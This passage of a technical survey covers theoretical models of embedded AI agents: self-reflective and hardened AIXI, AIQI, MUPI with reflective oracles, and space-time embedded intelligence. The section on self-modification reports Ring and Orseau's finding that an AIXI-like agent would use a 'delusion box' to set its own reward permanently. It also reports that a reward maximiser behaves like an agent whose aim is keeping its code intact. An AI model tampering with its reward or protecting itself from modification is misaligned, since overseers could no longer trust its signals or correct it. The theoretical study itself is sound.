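where $\xi$ now predicts both actions and percepts, $t$ is the current cycle and $\gamma_i$ is the discount on the reward in cycle $i$. Joint AIXI uses its mixture only to predict percepts and still plans its later actions. Self-reflective AIXI predicts those too. The oracle also makes the agent's policy part of its own hypothesis class, which removes the worry that Wyeth and Hutter raised about joint AIXI, that it might never learn to predict even a simple environment.

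Wyeth found that, with a reflective oracle, using one mixture and using two agree up to a constant factor, even though only the single mixture has hypotheses in which the same process determines the agent's actions and its surroundings. Let $\psi$ be Self-AIXI's mixture over environments, and write $\psi^\zeta$ for the distribution over histories in which $\zeta$ generates the actions and $\psi$ the percepts.

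One direction is easy because a single program can use $\zeta$ for every action and $\psi$ for every percept. This makes $\psi^\zeta$ one of the hypotheses in $\xi$, so $\xi$ dominates it.

For the other direction, split $\xi$ into its predictions of actions and its predictions of percepts. With the oracle's help, a program can compute each of these, so the first is a policy in Self-AIXI's class and the second is an environment. Let their prior weights be $\omega_0$ and $w_0$. By dominance,

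$$\zeta(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t}) \geq \omega_0 \prod_{i=1}^{t} \xi(a_i \mid h_{<i}), \qquad \psi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \geq w_0 \prod_{i=1}^{t} \xi(e_i \mid h_{<i}a_i),$$

where $h_{<i}$ is the history before cycle $i$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives $\psi^\zeta \geq \omega_0 w_0\,\xi$.

For example, if the two weights are $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-30}$, the total surprise of the separate mixtures exceeds that of the joint mixture by at most 50 bits, however long the history. The argument fails without an oracle, because the predictions of an ordinary universal mixture are only limit computable.

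Separate mixtures can imitate a joint one, as the example of the robot guessing which factory it is in shows. Joint AIXI inferred from its own decision to press the lever that it was probably in the factory where pressing pays. Self-AIXI does not make this inference directly, but one of its environments is a program that reads the robot's actions, makes the same inference and predicts payment with probability 0.8. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. The two agents therefore differ mainly in their starting bias. That bias can still matter in practice, because a constant factor limits the total error along a history but does not guarantee that they will agree about an action they have never tried.

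### Corrupted actions

Predicting one's own actions is useful when something may interfere with them. In an example by Soares, an agent can win extra prizes by solving a hard computational problem, but a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI could not understand this danger. Wyeth disagrees, because a physical approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn what happens when it runs them. He thinks a better example would be if the heat made the computer take actions the agent did not choose.

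Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler version, in which a robot cleans up after a nuclear accident and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. Suppose that closing a valve in a radioactive room gives a reward of 1, a job in a clean room gives 0.6, and the radiation lets the robot close the valve only 40% of the time. AIXI expects a reward of 1 from the radioactive room because it plans to close the valve. When it does something else, it treats that action as given and learns only that the wrong action does not close the valve. It then goes back, again planning to close the valve. With enough experience, self-reflective AIXI predicts that it will close the valve with probability 0.4, so it chooses the clean room.

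Wyeth and Hutter had earlier designed another solution, hardened AIXI, named after the hardening of electronics against radiation. The agent recalculates what it would have done at each past step. It treats these choices as its actions and whatever its body did as part of the environment. Interference with its choices is then another rule of the environment, which it can learn as AIXI ordinarily does. If the interference is computable, the agent's expected reward equals that of ordinary AIXI in a game whose rules include the interference.

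The two solutions differ when the interference is systematic. Suppose crossed wires make the robot turn right when it chooses left, and left when it chooses right. Hardened AIXI learns to choose right when it wants to turn left. Self-reflective AIXI keeps choosing left and turning right, because its formula selects the best movement as if the robot could make it now. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants if it has control. But a robot with crossed wires would be better off with the hardened version.

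| Agent | Radioactive room | Crossed wires | Sink or swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Keeps going back | Keeps turning the wrong way | Jumps |
| Hardened AIXI | Learns to avoid it | Learns to compensate | Jumps |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Learns to avoid it | Keeps turning the wrong way | Jumps only if $q$ is above 0.5 |

Self-reflective AIXI does better with milder interference. Wyeth considers a world with two kinds of situation. In the first, the agent's choice has no effect on what its body does. In the second, its body usually carries out the chosen action but has a small, equal chance of taking each of the other actions. The agent can do nothing about the first kind, but it still chooses the best action in the second. A more general result guarantees nearly optimal choices in the long run, but it assumes that the interference always leaves some minimum chance of every action. The agent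 then keeps getting evidence about actions it would not choose, unlike the agent in sink or swim.

Hardened AIXI does well in all three cases in the table. But like ordinary AIXI, it can represent damage only as interference with good choices, and it learns nothing about the world from its own choices. Self-reflective AIXI, by contrast, can predict that its computer will reason badly after an anvil lands on it, and it can learn from its own choice what a copy of itself is likely to do.

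### The self-trust theorem

An agent that doubts its own future actions can avoid the radioactive room, but the same doubt may keep it on the island. Wyeth tried to show that a moderate amount of trust in itself would be enough to prevent the second problem. His theorem concerns a deterministic environment $\psi$, and writes $\psi^{\pi_S}$ for the distribution over histories when the agent acts in it. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, according to the theorem, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that if

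$$\xi \geq (1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S},$$

the agent's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In other words, an agent that is nearly certain of its environment and of its own way of choosing should act almost as well as a planner.

The idea comes from the case of perfect self-knowledge, in which the agent correctly predicts its own policy after every history, including those it never produces. In sink or swim, such an agent knows that it would swim, so it jumps. In general, each of its actions is the best one, given that it will choose its later actions in the same way. Expanding this statement step by step gives the series of maxima in a planner's formula, so the agent's policy is optimal. Wyeth expected near-perfect self-knowledge to give near-optimal behaviour.

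He later added a note that the proof is broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it would not take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Sink or swim is an example of this underestimation. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows $\pi_S$ and gives the remaining 1% to a policy that jumps and sinks. The agent evaluates jumping by conditioning on having jumped. If $\pi_S$ stays on the island, this rules out the correct hypothesis about itself and leaves only the one in which it sinks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping then seems to be worth 0.05, so the agent stays and earns 0.5 instead of 0.95. Raising its confidence in $\pi_S$ to 99.9% doesn't help, because the sinking policy is still the only hypothesis left after a jump.

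The opposite behaviour is also consistent. If $\pi_S$ jumps, then jumping agrees with the agent's main hypothesis, and the agent expects to swim with probability 0.99. Jumping is then worth 0.941, more than waiting. The oracle determines which behaviour occurs. Wyeth suggests that "cooperative oracles", reflective oracles meant to select good outcomes where several are consistent, might repair the theorem.

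The same difficulty arises if such an agent reads its own source code. It may then become almost certain of its next action but still have to predict the result of taking a different one. It never divides by zero, because its mixture gives every finite history positive probability, but its estimate for the other action depends entirely on hypotheses it considers extremely unlikely. Wyeth lists this as an open problem. He also finds it clumsy to build in self-trust by raising the prior weight of one hypothesis, and would prefer to give the agent this knowledge as a logical statement.

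Nobody appears to have repaired the theorem since. In July 2026, *Announcing AIXI Labs*, which introduced a safety laboratory devoted to AIXI, still listed the question of how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves. Meulemans and colleagues independently developed a joint mixture with a grain of truth. They study the same one-step agent and a different construction of their own.

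### Exploration and AIQI

The self-trust theorem remains unproved, but Self-AIXI now has a convergence theorem without the off-policy condition. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee change the agent so that at each step it takes a random action with a small probability $\tau$ and otherwise chooses as before. They prove that its expected reward eventually stays within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from the point it has reached, where $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$. The agent's policy must still belong to its own policy class.

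Random actions ensure that the agent tests its beliefs about plans it would not otherwise follow. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, every action has a probability of at least 0.05, and every sequence of three actions has a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. The agent's predictions become accurate on average over its own behaviour, and since each short sequence has at least a fixed probability, they must become accurate after each of these sequences too. Discounting makes longer plans matter less and less. In sink or swim, the agent will eventually jump by accident and then almost certainly swim.

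Exploration also makes the agent try fatal actions. If one of two available actions is always fatal, an agent with $\tau = 0.01$ has less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 cycles. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker standard of success partly because agents that meet stronger standards of this kind are certain to die. Exploration closes the second gap in their theorem by changing the agent, but this does not show that an agent without exploration can trust itself.

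Kim and Lee developed their proof for a different agent, AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. AIQI directly predicts its return, the discounted total of its rewards over a fixed number of steps, from its history and the action it is considering. It has no separate models of its environment and its policy. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. AIQI learns an action's return only after those steps have passed, so it adds past returns to its history at regular intervals and uses several predictors in rotation.

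AIQI has the same kind of guarantee as Self-AIXI with exploration, which shows that a universal agent does not need an explicit model of the world. But AIQI still needs a grain of truth. Its returns depend on its later actions, so its hypothesis class must include the correct distribution of returns under its own policy, and that policy depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee again meet this condition with a reflective oracle.

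AIQI can also misjudge actions when it learns from another agent's history. In a version of Kim and Lee's example, a game gives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence of moves, 0 for starting it but making a mistake, and 0.3 for not starting. The previous player completed only 15% of the sequences it started. From this record, AIQI learns that starting has an expected reward of 0.15, so it usually doesn't start, although it could complete the sequence itself. AIXI would learn the rules of the game from the same record and plan to complete the sequence.

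## Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence: agent and world as one program

Meulemans and colleagues at Google arrived at an agent similar to self-reflective AIXI by starting from a different problem, how to learn among other learners. They point out that most reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour to past data, as if the environment would stay the same. But other agents in the environment change as they learn, so the agent has to predict them. Since they are also predicting it, it needs a model of itself too. The team calls its framework MUPI, from "Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence".

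### Universes instead of environments

Each hypothesis in MUPI is a universe $\lambda$, a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and percepts. A single program generates the agent's behaviour and everything around it, including any other agents. The Bayesian mixture of these universes, $\rho$, therefore contains a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e \mid ha)$. As in joint AIXI, both actions and percepts change the weights of the hypotheses.

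Meulemans and colleagues study two ways to act on these predictions. The embedded Bayes-optimal agent plans its whole future with the environment model and ignores the self-model, as joint AIXI does. A $k$-step planner chooses the best plan for its next $k$ actions and uses the self-model to predict its later actions. With $k = 1$, it follows the same rule as self-reflective AIXI.

Suppose every universe in the mixture is deterministic. Taking an action then rules out every universe where the agent does something else, so the agent picks the action that leaves the most weight on universes with high rewards. It acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in, although that universe was fixed from the start.

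These predictions are only sure to converge if the true universe has positive prior weight. For AIXI, the true environment doesn't depend on the agent's prior. A universe includes the agent, so a different prior may lead to different behaviour and thus to a different universe to learn. Meulemans and colleagues define the embedded version of the grain of truth problem accordingly. The task is to find a class of universes that contains:

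- every computable universe;
- every universe in which one or more embedded Bayesian agents, with universal priors over this same class, interact with a computable environment.

The class should also contain no more incomputable universes than this requires. The lower semicomputable universes fail the second condition for the same reason that AIXI lies outside its own hypothesis class. Reflective oracles solve the problem, and the proof needs only small changes to earlier work. A second solution uses a new oracle.

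### The reflective universal inductor

A reflective oracle answers questions about individual programs. The new oracle answers questions only about the agent's predictor, which Meulemans and colleagues call the reflective universal inductor, or RUI. They construct it as follows:

1. List all programs that can toss coins, print bits and put yes-or-no questions to an oracle $\tau$, whose answers are still unspecified.
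2. Choose a probability of "yes" for every question. Each program now prints its bits with definite probabilities. A fixed code translates the bits into actions and percepts, so each program defines a universe.
3. Add up these universes, with weights such as $2^{-K}$, to get a mixture $\rho_\tau$.
4. Require the oracle's answers to be correct about this mixture.

The question for the oracle is whether bit $b$ follows history $h$ with probability greater than $p$. If $\tau(b,p,h)$ is the probability that it answers yes, the requirement is

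$$\rho_\tau(b \mid h) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(b,p,h) = 1, \qquad \rho_\tau(b \mid h) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(b,p,h) = 0.$$

When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. The definition is circular because the mixture depends on the oracle's answers and the answers must describe the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, but they do not know whether it is unique.

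As with a reflective oracle, an agent can find a forecast by binary search and never has to simulate another agent that is simulating it. Ten queries about the next bit narrow the bit's probability to within 1/1000.

Before printing each bit, a program must calculate, without consulting the oracle, the maximum number of queries it will make for that bit. Meulemans and colleagues need this limit for their existence proof, and an example shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose a program has weight 0.2 in the mixture, and the other programs together contribute 0.3 to the probability that the first bit is 1, whatever the oracle does. The program repeatedly queries the oracle about whether the first bit will be 1 with probability greater than 0.4, and prints 1 as soon as the answer is "no".

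The oracle has no consistent way to answer, even at random. If it has any chance of answering no, the program eventually prints 1 and the mixture's probability is 0.5, so the oracle should always answer yes. But if it always answers yes, the program never prints anything and the probability stays at 0.3, so the oracle should always answer no.

Limiting the number of queries removes the contradiction. If the program can query the oracle only once and the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program prints 1 half the time. The mixture's probability is then exactly 0.4, so the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. With a limit of ten queries, the oracle must answer yes about 93% of the time. For any finite limit, the mixture's probabilities change continuously with the oracle's answers, but they can jump if queries are unlimited.

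### Two oracles compared

A reflective oracle needs no such limit because it may count the probability that a program prints nothing as probability of a 1. For example, a similar program that queries its own output and always gets the answer "yes" never prints anything. The RUI leaves that missing probability out of its forecasts.

| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the queries | Any program that uses the oracle | The mixture of all programs that use the oracle |
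| Probability that a program prints nothing more | Divided arbitrarily between 0 and 1 | Left out of the forecasts |
| Priors | Can differ between agents | The same for all agents |
| Planning | Over the whole future | Approximate, over a finite number of steps |

The arbitrary division in the second row does little harm to prediction, since the mixture still converges in every computable universe. But it prevents the mixture from assigning positive probability to the history ending, which the RUI can do.

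The RUI's main disadvantage is that agents using it to plan must approximate the value of an action, because the exact value can depend on infinitely many forecasts and so require infinitely many queries. If these agents look further ahead over time and their errors shrink to zero, their plans become nearly optimal by their own beliefs. This result does not need the off-policy condition that Catt and colleagues assumed for Self-AIXI.

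Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is not enough. In the sink-or-swim example, an agent that plans two steps ahead would jump, because its plan includes swimming. If reaching the far island took three correct decisions in the water, the same agent might not jump. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every fixed $k$, there are a universal machine and a computable environment in which a $k$-step planner never approaches the best plan. The theorem covers Self-AIXI, so it refutes the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their condition fails only in exotic hypothesis classes. Like the theorems about dogmatic priors, the proof relies on an unlucky choice of universal machine.

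### Functional similarity

Predicting actions and percepts together affects behaviour only if the agent's beliefs about itself are connected to its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection. Let $\lambda$ be the universe in which policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$. Its degree of functional similarity is

$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

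where $w(\pi)$ is the total prior weight of universes with that policy, and $w(\nu)$ the total weight of those with that environment. If $S$ is zero for every universe, the agent behaves like one with separate mixtures.

With a simplicity prior, the formula becomes roughly

$$S(\lambda) \approx K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda),$$

up to a constant. Functional similarity is then the number of bits saved by describing the agent and its environment together. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and its environment consists of a game that takes 100 bits and a second player with the same policy. Described separately, the policy and the environment take 2,100 bits. A single program for both needs the policy only once, so it takes little more than 1,100 bits, and the similarity is nearly 1,000 bits.

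Such similarities are common. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, or two agents may independently find the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior, whichever universal machine defines it, connects policies with environments, and that some pairs have arbitrarily high similarity. In their proof, the agent and its environment share a long subroutine that can be reconstructed from the behaviour of either.

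The benefit for prediction is less certain. The known upper bound on total prediction error is $S(\lambda)$ bits lower for the joint mixture than for separate ones, but actual errors may lie far below both bounds. Meulemans and colleagues note that two priors can make identical predictions even if only one of them connects policies with environments. On average over the prior, the joint mixture predicts at least as well as the separate ones. Wyeth showed that joint and separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor when a reflective oracle is available. This suggests that similarity matters most early on and for actions the agent has never tried.

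### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma once, against an exact copy of itself, has no chance to learn from experience. Suppose both players receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whatever that choice is. The expected payoffs are

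$$\text{cooperate: } 3q, \qquad \text{defect: } q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q.$$

Cooperation has the higher expected payoff if $q$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that knows it is playing a copy of itself has $q = 1$, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

Agents that play repeatedly can also discover that they are copies. Suppose two identical agents care only about the current round. Each gives probability 0.2 to the other being a copy and 0.8 to the other choosing by a fair coin, and neither treats its own choice as evidence for either hypothesis. A copy always makes the same choice as the agent, and a coin matches it half the time, so each matching round doubles the odds that the other is a copy.

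| Round | Probability of a copy | Probability of the same choice | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

Both agents defect twice and then cooperate forever. If the other player is not a copy and defects in round 3, the agent receives 0, rejects the copy hypothesis and defects from then on.

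Meulemans and colleagues analyse a harder version, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the other player is not a copy, its policy is drawn independently from the agent's prior over policies. Such a policy might also defect every time, so matching defections are weaker evidence that the other player is a copy. Let $m$ be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior always defects against a defector. The agents eventually cooperate if their prior probability of facing a copy is greater than $m/(1+m)$, and otherwise they defect forever. For $m = 0.1$, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

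Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high prior probability of a copy, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents. This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares the copy with one alternative at a time. There are many alternatives, and their combined weight does not shrink as the agents become more complex. The prior probability of a copy therefore depends mainly on how many extra bits it takes to tell the universal machine to use the same program twice. Mutual defection is also poor evidence of a common program because it is simple behaviour. Two agents that made the same complicated sequence of moves would have much better reason to think they were copies.

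### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In one of them, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own mixture, and each mixture correctly predicts the actual course of play. In repeated games, embedded Bayes-optimal agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection qualify.

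The difficulty lies in what the agents believe about choices they never make. Suppose one agent gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to mutual cooperation and $\varepsilon$ to mutual defection. However small $\varepsilon$ is, this agent believes that if it defects, the other player will too, so it cooperates. A second agent gives the remaining $\varepsilon$ to the case where it defects and the other player cooperates. It expects a payoff of 5 from defecting, so it defects. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, both agents become certain of mutual cooperation, and observing mutual cooperation cannot show which of them is right about defection.

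An embedded equilibrium settles this with the extra assumption that all players know a probability distribution over possible universes, which they use to judge actions that would otherwise have probability zero. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the players are copies in all these universes, but only mutual defection is one if the distribution holds the other player's strategy fixed. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under an assumption of this second kind. The case for cooperation therefore depends on which distribution is correct, and the theory takes that as given. For embedded equilibria, the convergence theorem for repeated games also requires all agents to have the same mixture.

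Outside repeated games with known payoffs, the concept of subjective embedded equilibrium excludes very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that dogmatic beliefs can make any set of deterministic policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Embedded agents can also hold a new kind of dogmatic belief, in which they take leaving their routine as evidence in itself that they live in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents but have not done so.

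In this general setting, an agent with AIXI's kind of hypotheses can also learn to cooperate with its twin if it has a hypothesis in which the environment copies its action. This hypothesis is false, since the agent's choice does not cause the twin's, but play between twins never contradicts it. MUPI's advantage here is that it correctly explains why the twins' actions match and gives a reason to take that explanation seriously from the start.

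### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would defect even against a perfect copy, as reflective AIXI does, because the agent's choice is evidence about the twin's but can't change it. Defecting gives the agent a payoff 2 higher if the twin cooperates and 1 higher if the twin defects. A causal version of MUPI would update the weights of universes using only percepts, not the agent's own actions.

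Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is correct for an agent that really is separate from the system it models, because its choice intervenes in that system from outside. An embedded agent's decision is one of the processes in its universe, so it is not an outside intervention. An agent that ignores the evidence its own choice provides makes worse predictions. They also give the practical reason that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions.

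This reply is stronger on prediction than on choice. A causal decision theorist can predict as confidently as anyone that the twin will make the same choice, and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. The convergence theorem does not settle the matter, because it holds for any policy as long as the mixture has a grain of truth. When the agents really are copies, two evidential agents receive 3 each, while two causal agents receive 1 each. But evidential agents lose when the connection exists only in their prior, as joint AIXI might in the example with two factories. Repeated play can correct this mistake, but in a single game the agent has only its prior.

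MUPI also offers an alternative to functional decision theory, which has an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Functional decision theory requires an account of what would follow if a fixed algorithm returned an output that it does not return, and nobody has made this mathematically precise. In MUPI, the agent is instead unsure which program it is, and it treats each possible action as evidence about that. Once the agent is nearly certain of its choice, its predictions about the other actions depend on unlikely hypotheses, as the beliefs about never defecting show.

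### Which problems it addresses

Genewein and colleagues credit this work with addressing both the embedding problem and the multi-agent problem. Their assessment is not independent, because Hutter co-authored both their paper and the MUPI paper.

The claim about multiple agents is largely right for prediction. Agents can have a grain of truth about a world that contains others like them, and their forecasts of one another become accurate. But like reflective AIXIs, they must all use the same oracle, and with the RUI they must also share a prior. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the agents a "precomputed consistency" and leave open how separately built agents could achieve something similar without it.

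The claim about embedding is only partly right, and Meulemans and colleagues claim less themselves. They say they address some of the difficulties in Demski and Garrabrant's survey, mainly how an agent can model a world that contains it. In an appendix, they list three requirements for a theory of embedded universal intelligence. The theory's classes of policies, environments and universes should contain all the computable ones, any policy combined with any environment should give a universe in the class, and the agent that reasons about these universes should be one of the policies. MUPI meets these requirements, with the RUI agents as close approximations, while AIXI and joint AIXI do not. But Meulemans and colleagues deliberately leave out cases in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy.

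Physical damage is one of these cases. Like self-reflective AIXI, a one-step planner can learn to expect wrong actions from a faulty chip and allow for them, provided that a program with access to the oracle can describe the fault. But the equilibrium theorems assume that the agent has an intact history, correctly calculates the action its formula selects, and always carries it out, so they don't apply to an agent whose memory or reasoning the damage has changed. It is also an open problem how an agent could safely rewrite its own algorithm or goals.

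MUPI also leaves out resource limits. The RUI restricts the number of queries per bit but not the computing time, so an agent can compute for any length of time while the environment stays unchanged. Although a MUPI agent believes that it is part of the world, its definition still assumes that its computation happens outside the world. The agents are also incomputable, and practical approximations would probably lose the grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether the benefits would then fade gradually or disappear.

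## Space-time embedded intelligence: an agent computed by its environment

Every agent described so far, including MUPI's, can think for any length of time while its environment stays unchanged. In 2012, the AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this advantage by defining an agent whose program the environment stores, runs and can rewrite. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau described the problem as finding which initial setting of the bits in a block of memory, on a computer in a realistic environment, leads to the best expected future.

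Space-time embedded intelligence replaces AIXI rather than repairs it, because its definition no longer contains an agent that chooses actions. Someone chooses a program once, and the laws of the environment determine everything after that.

### Self-modification, delusion and survival

Orseau and Ring worked toward this definition in two 2011 papers about agents whose code is part of the environment. In one, the environment can read the agent's code but only the agent can change it. Such an agent is mortal in the sense that it can turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its goal. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way if it makes itself unable to choose any further action. An agent that maximises expected utility accepts, and ends up with very little if it was wrong about the offer.

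*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the environment and the agent's sensors and runs any program the agent sends it. The agent can therefore decide what it will observe. The paper argues that an agent like AIXI will use the box to set its own reward to 1 forever. If the agent would otherwise expect an average reward of $\bar r$, it does this once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. Agents that pursue a goal defined by their observations, or that try to predict their observations correctly, also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge does not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from data it has written itself.

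Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that an agent with a delusion box risks losing its code. In a simplified case, the only program that can replace the agent is a "simpleton" that always receives reward 0. The ideal reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. In both papers, however, an infinitely fast device outside the environment executes the code.

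### Legg's measure and Russell's bounded optimality

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, build their definition from two earlier ways of scoring a program. One is Shane Legg's measure, Legg-Hutter intelligence, in which $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi$$

The sum covers only environments in which an agent's lifetime reward never exceeds 1. AIXI has the highest score by definition. But the measure doesn't account for how much computation an agent needs, and a machine built to achieve the highest score would compute forever without taking an action.

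Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, from 1995, includes this cost. It starts from a particular computer $M$ and the set $\Pi^M$ of programs that $M$ can run. The environment moves on at fixed intervals, for example every 0.01 seconds, whether or not the program has finished. If it has not, the computer sends a default action and the program continues its calculation in the next interval. A program that thinks for three seconds thus lets about 300 default actions pass. The best program is

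$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^M} \sum_q p(q)\,u\big(h(\pi,q)\big),$$

where $h(\pi,q)$ is the history that program $\pi$ produces in environment $q$, $p(q)$ is the probability of that environment, and $u$ is the utility of the history. Here the maximum ranges over programs instead of actions. The program itself does not have to search for the best action, and a quick rule of thumb may score higher than a careful search.

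Orseau and Ring first combine the two. They replace Russell's set of environments with a universal mixture $\rho$, and let the program rewrite itself. At each step, the program $\pi_t$ reads the last observation and outputs an action together with the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run next. It has a fixed number of computation steps and a fixed number of bits for both its code and its memory. Its value after history $h$ is

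$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(hao) + V(\pi_{t+1}, hao)\big],$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$ and all the weights add up to 1. Since the program reads only the last observation, it has to write anything it wants to remember into its own next version. No algorithm can compute which program has the highest value, but that program is itself an ordinary one that a computer could run.

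### Moving the agent into the environment

This combined agent still has private memory. Orseau and Ring next place its code and memory in the environment and call the result a space-embedded agent. The program now only proposes its successor, and the environment returns the program that runs next, which may be the proposed one, a damaged version or something entirely different. The agent can predict changes to its own code, for example that its engineers will install new sensors, which AIXI cannot do even in principle.

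Separate channels for actions and observations are then unnecessary, because the environment can read what the program has written in its memory and write information there for the program to use. An action is one setting of the memory bits, and an observation is their setting after the environment has written to them.

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, published by Orseau and Ring the same year, examines what an agent can still be sure of if only its memory is exposed to tampering. A deterministic agent can prove that its memory is false if it finds an action there that it would never have taken. But an environment that can predict the agent can fill the false memory with actions the agent would have taken. Orseau and Ring argue that a reward-maximising agent eventually becomes predictable in some environments, which could then switch its memory back and forth between two false pasts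 without contradiction.

They also prove that exposed memory can make randomness necessary. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each step. The environment gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's action differs from the one it took at step 2. A deterministic agent in the same state always does the same thing, so it never receives a reward. An agent that tosses a coin is rewarded half the time. AIXI never needs to randomise, because its memory is always complete and correct.

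A space-embedded agent still relies on an outside computer that runs its code instantly. The last step is to let the environment do this work too. What the program writes is then just another event in the environment, with a probability that $\rho$ supplies. Orseau and Ring merge the program's half of each step with the environment's half, and only a sequence of memory states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ remains. They call the result a space-time-embedded agent:

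$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^L} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The square bracket contains the weighted utility of the present step plus the value of everything after it. The factor $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the agent's part of the world will next be in state $\pi_t$, given all its earlier states. The earlier states matter because the present one does not show everything about the rest of the world. The sum averages over every state that could come next, including those in which nothing like the original program remains.

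Unlike AIXI's formula, this definition maximizes only once, over the set $\Pi^L$ of initial programs of at most $L$ bits. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long, because nothing is known about the environment at the start and more prepared responses could always help. Orseau and Ring interpret $L$ as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. Later states need no length limit because the environment determines how much memory the program can acquire. The definition also needs no time limit, because the program computes only as fast as the environment runs it.

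### A heart in the Game of Life

To illustrate the definition, Orseau and Ring use the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, every cell changes according to the same rule, which depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours. The game can simulate any computer. The agent's initial program is a square of cells, and the cells around it can be in any state. The square contains a particular pattern, the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

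The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, with each step weighted. It might contain machinery that detects and blocks gliders, or that moves the heart out of their way. Nothing in the square has to represent the utility function.

A toy version shows how the definition counts the cost of thinking. Suppose an unshielded heart survives each step with probability 0.8, a shielded heart is safe forever, and step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. A program that never builds a shield is worth

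$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\,0.8^t = \sum_{t=1}^\infty 0.4^t = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.667.$$

If the heart is exposed for $n$ steps before the shield is ready, the value is $2/3 + 0.4^n/3$. In the table, the rough shield lets the heart survive each later step with probability 0.95.

| Initial program | Steps exposed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a perfect shield at once | 1 | 0.800 |
| Builds a rough shield at once | 1 | 0.762 |
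| Thinks briefly, then builds a perfect shield | 2 | 0.720 |
| Thinks longer, then builds a perfect shield | 3 | 0.688 |
| Never builds a shield | all | 0.667 |

The definition contains no term for computing time, but two extra steps of thought still lower the agent's score by 0.112, because gliders keep arriving while the program calculates. A rough shield that is ready after one step is better than a perfect one that takes three, provided it raises the chance of survival above about 84% per step. AIXI could not make this comparison, because its planning takes no time.

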